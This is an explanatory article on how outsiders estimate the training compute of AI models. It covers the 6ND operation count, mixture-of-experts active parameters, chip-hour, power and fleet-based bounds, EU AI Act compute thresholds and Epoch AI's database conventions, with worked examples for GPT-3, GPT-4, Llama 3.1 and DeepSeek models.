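# Estimating AI training compute from public data, and whether it keeps rising while reported parameter counts stay flat

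## What training compute and parameter counts measure

Published parameter counts for notable AI models have stayed near one trillion for three years, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. Estimates of training compute have kept rising over the same period, although the leading developers now disclose neither number.

A model's parameter count measures its size, and its training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train it. Researchers, investors and regulators use both to judge the scale of an AI project, and for the largest projects they now have to infer both from public data.

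### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and a fixed design, its architecture, that combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are often fragments of words. Training adjusts the parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a dataset that may contain trillions of tokens, and the training software changes the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the error.

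All training after pretraining is called post-training. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer that publishes its methods, describes the sequence for its V4 models. The company first makes a specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, by training the pretrained model on selected examples. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the specialist attempts tasks and the company adjusts its parameters toward the attempts that score highly. Finally, it trains a single model to match the specialists' output. Inference, which means running a finished model for users, changes no parameters and does not count as training. The compute used to generate output during reinforcement learning does count. For example, most of the training compute that researchers attribute to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, was used for simulated games.

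Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second, so it relates to FLOP as speed does to distance. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, the research group Epoch AI puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which about 1,600 A100s could perform in a week at their peak rate. Real training runs achieve perhaps 30–50% of the peak rate, a share known as utilization, so finishing the same job in a week would take roughly 3,200 to 5,300 chips.

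Published training figures differ in what they include. DeepSeek (2024) reported 2.788 million chip-hours for its V3 model, of which pretraining took 2.664 million, an extension to longer inputs took 119,000 and post-training took only 5,000. The total excludes earlier research and trial runs, as well as any compute used to develop R1, the separate reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later stages usually added only around 1%. That was reasonable at the time, but current reasoning models have since come to rely on heavy reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a pretraining-only count may now miss a good deal of compute.

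### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A dense model, such as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many smaller blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, are active for a given token. In its mixture-of-experts layers, a routing step scores how well the token matches each of 256 experts. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. A shared expert also processes every token.

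The total count determines how much memory the model needs, because the next token may go to any of the experts. The active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires. DeepSeek-V3 stores nearly four times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses about a fifth as many per token. A model reported only as having "a trillion parameters" could be dense, or it could have V3's proportions, with some 55 billion active parameters and roughly one-eighteenth of the dense model's arithmetic per token.

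### From parameter counts to training compute

Until about 2022, forecasters had good reasons to follow parameter counts. The counts were easier to determine than training compute. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, assembled counts for 238 notable systems and noted that a reader could usually work out the figure from the architecture when a paper omitted it. Model size had also begun to grow much faster. Across all the systems in their data, it grew by about a quarter each year before 2018 and, on a single fitted trend, close to eightfold each year from 2018 to 2022.

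The other reason came from early research on scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's scale to its performance, which found that performance improved predictably with parameter count. The recommendation at the time was to use a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more tokens. Developers followed it, and as a result most of the largest dense models of 2020 to 2022 were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Because the amount of data was nearly constant, compute rose with parameter count, which made parameter count a fair stand-in for compute.

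In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, but more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests. A ranking by parameter count would have put Gopher first, and a ranking by training compute would have put the two level, which is also wrong but a smaller error.

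Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, reached well over a trillion parameters in 2021. Villalobos and colleagues found that a few early models of this type made the largest language models appear to shrink over time. Without them, the trend was flat. The plateau in reported parameter counts thus began earlier than the AI Index's three years might suggest, at least among the small group of largest language models.

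The table compares some documented models. The last column shows active parameters multiplied by pretraining tokens, relative to GPT-3. This product is roughly proportional to pretraining compute.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Active parameters × tokens (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.6 |
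| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 31 |

The figures for the first three models come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and those for the last two from DeepSeek. Gopher and Chinchilla had the same compute budget, so the gap between 1.6 and 1.9 indicates roughly how imprecise the product is. Between GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, total parameters rose ninefold and active parameters fell by more than two-thirds, while the product rose about thirtyfold. Most of that increase came from data, which neither parameter count measures.

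The EU's AI Act refers to models with "at least a billion of parameters". In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission replaced this with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, the training compute typical for a model of that size with a large training set. The Commission chose compute because it combines parameters and training examples in one number. Heim and Koessler add that developers can change a parameter count without much effect on capability, for instance by adding experts or by pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little.

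Training compute is a better record than parameter count of how much a developer put into a model, but it does not measure capability. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy", and better training methods let later models do more with the same number of operations.

### Epoch AI's model database

Most public figures for training compute and parameter counts, including those in the AI Index's charts, come from a single database that Epoch AI maintains. It began as the dataset for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which covered just over 100 milestone systems. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Records* listed 3,731 models, of which 64% had a parameter count and 38% had a training compute figure.

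That coverage spans decades of published research and many open models, so it is a poor guide to the newest commercial systems, whose parameter counts are often missing. Epoch AI also grades each entry by its least certain figure, so points that look alike on a chart can rest on very different evidence. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of three, "likely" within a factor of ten, and "speculative" within a factor of about thirty.

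Two of the database's labels recur in almost every discussion of trends. The first is "notable". Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model earns it by meeting any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark;
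- comparable historical significance;
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

About 1,128 models qualify. Stanford HAI warns that they are a curated list, not a sample of all AI development. The rules also favour models trained at large scale, because high cost alone qualifies a model and the rules generally favour the version of a model family that used the most compute. Analyses up to at least 2024 used a citation threshold of 1,000, which has since changed.

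In its database, Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it ranked among the top five by training compute on its release date, whereas in ordinary speech the word suggests the most capable systems. The database has 138 frontier models. Older analyses used the top ten, but the change probably matters little for growth rates, since Epoch AI tried every cut-off from one to twenty in its 2024 analysis and got broadly stable results. Defining the frontier by compute matters more, because this can exclude a very capable model that needed unusually little compute, and a model without a compute estimate cannot be ranked at all. Parameter count plays no part in the definition, so a model can qualify even if its size is unknown.

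### The order of methods

When a developer publishes little, estimators generally begin with the evidence that requires the fewest assumptions. Epoch AI's *Estimation* starts with a reported figure if there is one, then tries a count of operations, then a calculation from hardware, and uses benchmark scores when other details are scarce. It prefers counting operations to calculating from hardware because the hardware calculation usually involves a guess about utilization. For closed models, estimators can also infer the model's size and count operations from that before turning to benchmarks.

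1. **A disclosed figure** needs a developer that publishes its training compute and makes clear which stages of training the number covers.
2. **Operation counting** needs the number of active parameters and the number of tokens the model processed in training, including any repeated passes over the same data.
3. **Hardware and time** needs the type and number of chips, the length of the run, the numerical format (which affects a chip's peak rate) and the utilization.
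4. **Inferred model size** needs indirect evidence such as the price of the model's output, its speed or its recall of obscure facts, plus a separate estimate of training tokens to turn size into compute.
5. **Benchmark scores** need results for the model on several tests and for comparable models with known compute, and the resulting figure cannot then serve as evidence of how compute affects those same scores.

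## Counting operations from parameters and training tokens

Anyone who knows a model's size and the number of tokens it processed in training can estimate its pretraining compute with one multiplication:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six, and people still use the formula to estimate compute.

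### Where the six comes from

Almost all of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, which turns a token into a prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters.

The backward pass computes how each parameter contributed to the prediction error. It needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One traces the error back to the layer's inputs so the calculation can continue into the previous layer, and the other computes how the layer's own parameters should change. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N operations per token, which brings the total to about 6N.

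D counts tokens processed, so a dataset the model goes through twice counts twice. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) gives the extreme case of a model with 2.6 billion parameters that made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. That comes to about 10 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting the dataset only once would give 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 164.

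Two conventions can also change the result. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total, while Epoch AI counts them as two. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table out of N. This table holds the numbers that represent each vocabulary entry, and the model looks up a row in it without multiplying anything. Leaving it out hardly matters for a large model. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a vocabulary of 128,000 entries with 16,384 numbers each makes 2.1 billion parameters, or about 0.5% of the model.

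### Two worked examples

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every parameter counts. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion pretraining tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's disclosed total is 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The company may well have used the same formula, in which case the match confirms little beyond the arithmetic. DeepSeek's engineers provide a better check in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which compares the training compute of several models. They put Llama 405B at 2,448 billion operations per token, within 1% of the 2,430 billion the formula gives.

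For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, N has to be the number of active parameters:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Zhao and colleagues report that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, while the formula gives 222 billion. Multiplied by the same number of tokens, their figure comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the formula's total is about 11% too low.

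| Calculation | N | D | 6ND | Using the developer's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3, total parameters (wrong) | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

The last row uses DeepSeek's headline parameter count, which gives an estimate 18 times the correct figure. That estimate would make V3 look like a bigger training run than Llama 3.1 405B, although V3 took about a tenth as much compute. It would also put V3 far above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act can classify a model as posing systemic risk, when the correct figure is about a third of that level. Some listings give V3 685 billion parameters, which would make the error slightly worse. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models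 with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that the higher number includes a 14-billion-parameter module that predicts additional tokens.

### Long inputs

Attention is the step in which a token draws information from the tokens before it. The comparisons between tokens take arithmetic that the parameter count does not capture, and the amount grows with the length of the input. Kaplan and colleagues put the cost at 2 × layers × input length × width for each token in the forward pass, where width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model. Training triples this, as it does for the rest of the model. Since N is about 12 × layers × width² in a standard design, attention raises the 6N by a fraction equal to

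input length ÷ (12 × width)

Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. Meta pretrained it mainly on inputs of 8,192 tokens, for which attention adds about 4% to the operation count. In a later stage, Meta extended the inputs to 131,072 tokens, for which attention adds about 67%.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) finds that attention is the only source of error in 6ND large enough to matter, but notes that other researchers count twice as many operations for it as Kaplan does. They probably disagree about whether to count every pair of tokens. A token attends only to the tokens before it, which on average make up half of the input. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) count only that half in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*. Counting every pair doubles the operations for attention and raises Llama's 4% to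 8%.

Attention probably also accounts for most of the gap between 222 and 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3, and the extra prediction module for some of the rest. Developers tend to leave the longest inputs until the end of pretraining, which limits how much those inputs add to total compute. The stage that extended V3's inputs took about 4% of its chip time.

The Commission's guidelines appear to misstate the condition for ignoring attention. Kaplan and colleagues left attention out of their count because the width of their models was far above one-twelfth of the input length. A footnote in the guidelines compares the number of parameters, rather than the width, with one-twelfth of the input length. For an input of 131,072 tokens, a model would meet this condition if it had far more than 10,923 parameters, as every modern language model does. Under the test as written, developers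 would therefore never have to add the operations used for attention.

### Models built on an earlier base

Many developers start from an existing model and train it further. The formula then covers only the new tokens, so the estimator has to add the compute that went into the original:

C = C(base) + 6 × N × D(new)

Both the Commission and Epoch AI include the base model's compute. Epoch AI records fine-tuning (later training on a smaller, more specific dataset) in a separate column. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has no separate entries for the many fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B.

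Under EU law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens and far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

### Which stages count

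The formula gives the compute needed to process a set of tokens, but the estimator still has to decide which tokens to include. The Commission's guidelines have the most detailed public rules for this. For a model without systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters counts. The test for systemic risk uses a broader cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

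| Activity | In the EU's cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
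| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer had to generate them all to find those 10. If the experiment fails and the developer throws away all the results, the Commission doesn't count any of the compute used to generate them.

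This rule can matter a great deal for small models. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter of the generating model, and training on that token takes about six per parameter of the model being trained. If the generating model is more than three times the size of the model being trained, generating the data takes more compute than training on it, even if the developer keeps every sample.

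The rules are more lenient about distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. They exclude the compute used to train the parent model, but apparently include the compute it uses to generate private training data. On a plain reading, DeepSeek-V3's total would include the compute used to generate the R1 outputs for its post-training, if those outputs stayed private, but not the compute used to train R1.

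A total that leaves out research and failed runs can miss most of a project's computing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that development, as opposed to the final training runs, took 82.2% of the chip-hours in the project it studied. A cumulative total under the EU rules therefore measures the computing that went into the finished model, which can be far less than the developer used to produce it.

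The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* let developers choose their own method, provided that they document their assumptions and that, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Using 6ND for V3 would meet that margin, but using V3's total parameter count for N would put the estimate far outside it. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they set out how the Commission will interpret the law, which it has had the power to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026.

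DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. The 6ND estimate is therefore 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the EU's threshold, before counting attention or any post-training. With the permitted 30% error, the range is 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 6ND alone is not enough to determine whether the model exceeds the threshold.

Epoch AI's convention is simpler. Like the Commission, Epoch gives every operation equal weight regardless of numerical precision, but its estimation guide has no separate rules for synthetic data or distillation. Its tightest confidence grade allows an error of a factor of three. This is accurate enough to track trends over several orders of magnitude, but an entry in the database may not match the cumulative total that a developer would have to calculate under EU rules.

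### One chart, several definitions

Charts that compare models from different developers often mix these definitions, usually because the public information leaves no alternative. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model for mathematics. Its opening chart plots scores on AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition for school students, against training compute. Limite scores 94.01% with 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the paper describes as one to three orders of magnitude less compute than models with matching scores used.

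All the compute figures use 6ND, but an appendix explains that they cover different stages:

- Limite's figure includes pretraining, distillation and fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning.
- The figure for VibeThinker 3B covers only one stage, its training on code.
- The figure for MiniCPM5 2B covers only 1 trillion tokens of "midtraining", a stage between pretraining and post-training. An arrow on the chart marks the missing pretraining.
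- The Qwen3.5 figures assume the same 36 trillion tokens that the developer reported for the previous generation, Qwen3.

Leaving out reinforcement learning lowers Limite's compute estimate, but leaving out earlier training also lowers the estimates for VibeThinker and MiniCPM5. The reinforcement learning omitted for Limite may also be fairly small. Based on the batch sizes and response limits that Prignano and colleagues report, the first two of its three reinforcement learning runs generated at most about 11 billion tokens up to the versions they kept, compared with 237 billion tokens of pretraining. The distillation data could matter more, because 6ND counts the compute used to train Limite on millions of worked solutions but not the compute used to generate them.

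Despite these problems, Limite probably needed little compute, at least compared with the larger models. The exact distance between two points on the chart is much less informative, because one point may include pretraining and the other may not.

### Why the formula undercounts reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the text it trains on, whereas pretraining uses text that already exists. Besta and colleagues divide each round of reinforcement learning into generation, assessment (by a program or another model) and training.

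Generating each token takes about 2N operations, since every new token needs a forward pass. Training on the finished attempt requires another forward pass and a backward pass, which together take the usual 6N per token. Many developers also run a reference model, a frozen copy of the old version that helps keep the new one from drifting too far from it, which adds another 2N per token.

Researchers disagree on how much of this to include. *BREAD* (2025) counts one forward and one backward pass for each attempt and does not count generation separately. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) adds generation, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds both generation and the reference model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the common method that uses the most compute, also needs a reward model to score attempts and a critic, a model that predicts the score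 and must also be trained. The table shows the approximate compute per generated token, excluding the prompt and the extra compute for attention. Its last row applies the formulas of Besta and colleagues and assumes that all four models are the same size.

| What the estimate includes | Operations per generated token | Share captured by 6N |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the attempt (*BREAD*) | 6N | 100% |
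| Generation and training (*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*) | 8N | 75% |
| Generation, reference model and training (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*) | 10N | 60% |
| PPO with reference, reward and critic models | 20N | 30% |

Discarded attempts widen the gap between the standard estimate and the actual compute. Limite's developers, for example, dropped groups of attempts that carried no useful training signal. If a developer generates four attempts of equal length for every one it trains on, each token used in training requires 8N operations for generation and 6N for the update, even without a reference model. The standard 6N counts 43% of that total. The Commission's rule on discarded synthetic data suggests that all four attempts belong in the cumulative total, although its guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning attempts by name.

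Long responses also require more compute for attention, especially in small models. Limite's final run allowed responses of up to 126,976 tokens. Although only a quarter of the model's layers attend to the whole input, a response of that length would still take roughly three times the compute per token estimated from the parameter count alone.

These corrections are of little use if the developer does not publish the number of tokens it generated. An estimate based only on the pretraining count leaves out reinforcement learning. This omission made almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3, which had very little post-training, but it makes a large difference for some newer projects. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, against 327 for the project's other training stages combined, excluding the original pretraining of the models it adapted. Failed attempts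 took another 775 chip-hours, which the EU rules would probably exclude.

However, chip-hours exaggerate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic. In the training runs described by *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84–91% of the time when responses were limited to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or higher. But generation accounts for only 20–25% of the operations in the 8N and 10N totals above. It takes so much of the time because a model has to produce tokens one after another, which uses chips inefficiently, and because chips that finish early have to wait for the longest answer. In one step, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* found that the chips that update the model also spent about 75% of their time waiting for new attempts.

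If a project reports both the tokens used in reinforcement learning and the chip-hours, applying 6ND to the tokens gives a low estimate of compute, and multiplying the chip-hours by an ordinary pretraining utilization will probably give a high one.

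## Estimating compute from chips, time, power and money

An outsider who does not know how many tokens a model processed cannot use 6ND, but may be able to find out what hardware the developer used and for how long. The hardware method then gives training compute as the product of four terms:

C ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Some developers report the first two terms together, as chip-hours or chip-days. OpenAI, for example, wrote that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image-completion model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. The V100 is an Nvidia chip, two generations older than the H100. OpenAI did not say which number format it used, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilization of 30%:

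2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

### Finding the four terms

| Term | Usual evidence | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Papers, company statements, supplier announcements, leaks | Counting a whole cluster when the run used part of it |
| Time | Reported chip-hours, or start and release dates | Counting months of testing as training |
| Peak FLOP/s | The chip maker's documentation | Using the peak for a different number format |
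| Utilization | The developer's own figure, or similar runs | Combining it with the wrong peak |

If a developer does not name its chip, the estimator has to guess it from the company and the year. For instance, Epoch AI would assume that Google used whichever generation of its own TPU chips was current at the time.

Training time is often hard to determine for closed models. The time between a cluster's opening and a model's release gives an upper limit, but it usually includes post-training, safety testing and days when the chips were idle or under repair. A reported number of chip-hours avoids this problem, although it can include time lost to failures.

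Utilization is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If utilization is within Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50%, an estimate that assumes 40% will be off by at most a third, which is small compared with the other possible errors. Epoch AI still grades an estimate as "confident" if utilization is the only term it had to assume.

The range does not suit every chip or every kind of training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same peak speed but moves data more slowly, so it is idle more of the time. They assume a still lower range for reinforcement learning because generating text uses chips inefficiently. The article gives this range as 5–20%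 in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix, which suggests that outsiders know little about the true figure.

### Peak speeds in 16-bit and 8-bit formats

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. With fewer bits, it can perform more operations each second, but less precisely. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that, 1,979 trillion, with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's headline speeds are double these, but they apply only when half of the model's numbers are zero and the chip skips them. Large training runs rarely use this feature, known as sparsity. A listed speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s could therefore be the H100's 16-bit speed with sparsity or its 8-bit speed without it.

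The choice of number format can double a compute estimate, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. DeepSeek did most of the model's matrix multiplication in 8-bit numbers, and pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could perform 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. An operation count based on DeepSeek's own figures gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so utilization was 39% of the 16-bit peak, or just under 20% of the 8-bit peak.

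An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and the number format might have combined the 8-bit peak with a plausible utilization of 40% and got 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the correct figure. Utilization is only meaningful together with the peak speed it refers to. The usual 30–50% comes largely from runs that used 16-bit numbers, and developers sometimes quote utilization against the 16-bit peak even when they train in 8-bit.

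Specialists do not always use the same peak either. Denain and Wu use 1,513 trillion FLOP/s as the H800's 8-bit peak, which matches a lower-power version of the chip, but their 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s matches the faster version. This affects only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, whose estimated cost is about 30% higher than it would be with the faster version's 8-bit peak.

Training compute can be harder to estimate for older and smaller projects than for recent ones. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on a single V100, but its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's dedicated matrix units. According to Epoch AI, these two missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four, even though the chip and the training time are known exactly.

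### GPT-4

The best-known use of the hardware method is for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without disclosing its training compute. Secondhand reports that year gave 25,000 A100 chips, a run of 90 to 100 days and a utilization of roughly one-third. The A100's 16-bit peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s. Using the middle of the reported duration, 95 days:

25,000 × (95 × 86,400 seconds) × (312 × 10¹²) × ⅓ = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

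A run of 90 days would give 2.0 × 10²⁵ and one of 100 days 2.2 × 10²⁵.

Only one of the four terms, the A100's peak speed, has an official source. The number of chips, the duration and the utilization all come from leaks that OpenAI has not confirmed. The range of 2.0 to 2.2 × 10²⁵ is narrow because it covers only uncertainty about the length of the run and assumes the leaks are otherwise right. If the leaker was mistaken about which run they described, all three leaked terms could be wrong at once.

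Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a grade that allows for an error of about thirty times in either direction. That range is probably too wide for this model. An error that large would mean GPT-4 used either about 7 × 10²³ FLOP or less, only about twice GPT-3's total, or more than 6 × 10²⁶, which would have required several hundred thousand A100s for the same period. An error of two or three times seems much more plausible.

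### Converting power into chips

For more recent models, outsiders often know how much electricity a data centre or a company has without knowing how many chips it runs. Epoch AI's formula for power draw links the two:

power = chips × power per chip × server overhead × facility overhead

An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. Epoch AI sets server overhead, which covers the processors, networking and fans around the chips, at 1.82, because an Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and the chips account for 5.6 of them. It sets facility overhead, which covers cooling and other losses in the building, at 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's disclosures. Multiplying the rated power by both overheads gives about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, so 100 megawatts can supply roughly 73,000 chips. If these chips ran for 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would perform 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

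A real contract gives nearly the same ratio, about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, describes a deal in which Anthropic rents more than 220,000 chips from SpaceX with more than 300 megawatts of power.

The formula needs adjusting for other chips. Newer chips draw more power but perform more operations per watt, so assuming that a modern fleet consists of H100s underestimates its compute. The estimate also depends on whether the reported megawatts cover the whole facility or only the computing equipment. If they cover only the equipment, there is no facility overhead to subtract, and the same number of megawatts supplies about 8% more H100s.

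When a company does not publish a power figure, researchers can estimate it from satellite images and permits. Images show when buildings go up and how many cooling units are on or beside them. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units set a rough limit on the power of the chips inside. Permits for gas turbines and backup generators often list the equipment's capacity, and utility documents may give the size of the grid connection.

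These records tend to overstate how much computing is in progress. Operators install spare generators and cooling, and a finished building may take months to fill with chips. An outside observer may be able to tell that a site has 300 megawatts of working hardware, but the records cannot show whether the chips are training one large model, running thousands of small experiments or answering customers' questions.

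### What a whole fleet could do

OpenAI has disclosed the power of its entire fleet, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The table converts these figures into an equivalent number of H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and then into the most compute the fleet could have put into a single 90-day run at 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed.

| End of year | Power | Equivalent H100s | Upper bound for a 90-day run |
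|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 145,000 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 436,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.38 million | 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The first row is probably too high even for an upper bound, because much of the 2023 fleet was likely A100s, which perform about half as many operations per watt. The last row may be too low, because OpenAI had many newer chips by the end of 2025 and may train in 8-bit formats.

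GPT-4 shows how far an actual run can fall below such a bound. An A100 is rated at 400 watts, so with the same overheads the 25,000 chips in the leaked reports would have drawn about 20 megawatts. That is a tenth of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the year it released the model. Assuming that the whole end-of-2023 fleet spent 90 days on GPT-4 would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about twenty. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI finished the run long before the end of 2023, when it did not yet have all of those chips.

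### A 300-megawatt training run

To estimate the largest runs behind the models of 2026, an outsider has to assume how much of a fleet the developer devoted to one model. Suppose the share was 300 megawatts, a little under a sixth of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. That is enough for about 200,000 H100s at a rounded 1.5 kilowatts each. With an 8-bit peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a utilization of 40% and a run of three months, or 7.9 million seconds:

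200,000 × (7.9 × 10⁶ seconds) × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The choice of chip makes little difference here. The same power could supply about 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, each with an 8-bit peak of 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, giving a total within a few per cent of the first.

The other assumptions matter more. Each row of the table changes only what it names and keeps the rest of the calculation as above.

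| Assumption | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 8-bit, 40% utilization, three months | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 16-bit peak | 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 30% utilization | 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 50% utilization | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Two months | 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Four months | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 16-bit, 30% utilization, two months | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 8-bit, 50% utilization, four months | 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The estimates range from 3.2 × 10²⁶ to 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or roughly 15 to 100 times the estimate for GPT-4. The highest is nearly seven times the lowest. They are also proportional to the assumed power of 300 megawatts, which no developer has confirmed for any particular model. A run of the same length on 150 megawatts would use half as many chips, cost half as much and produce half the total compute.

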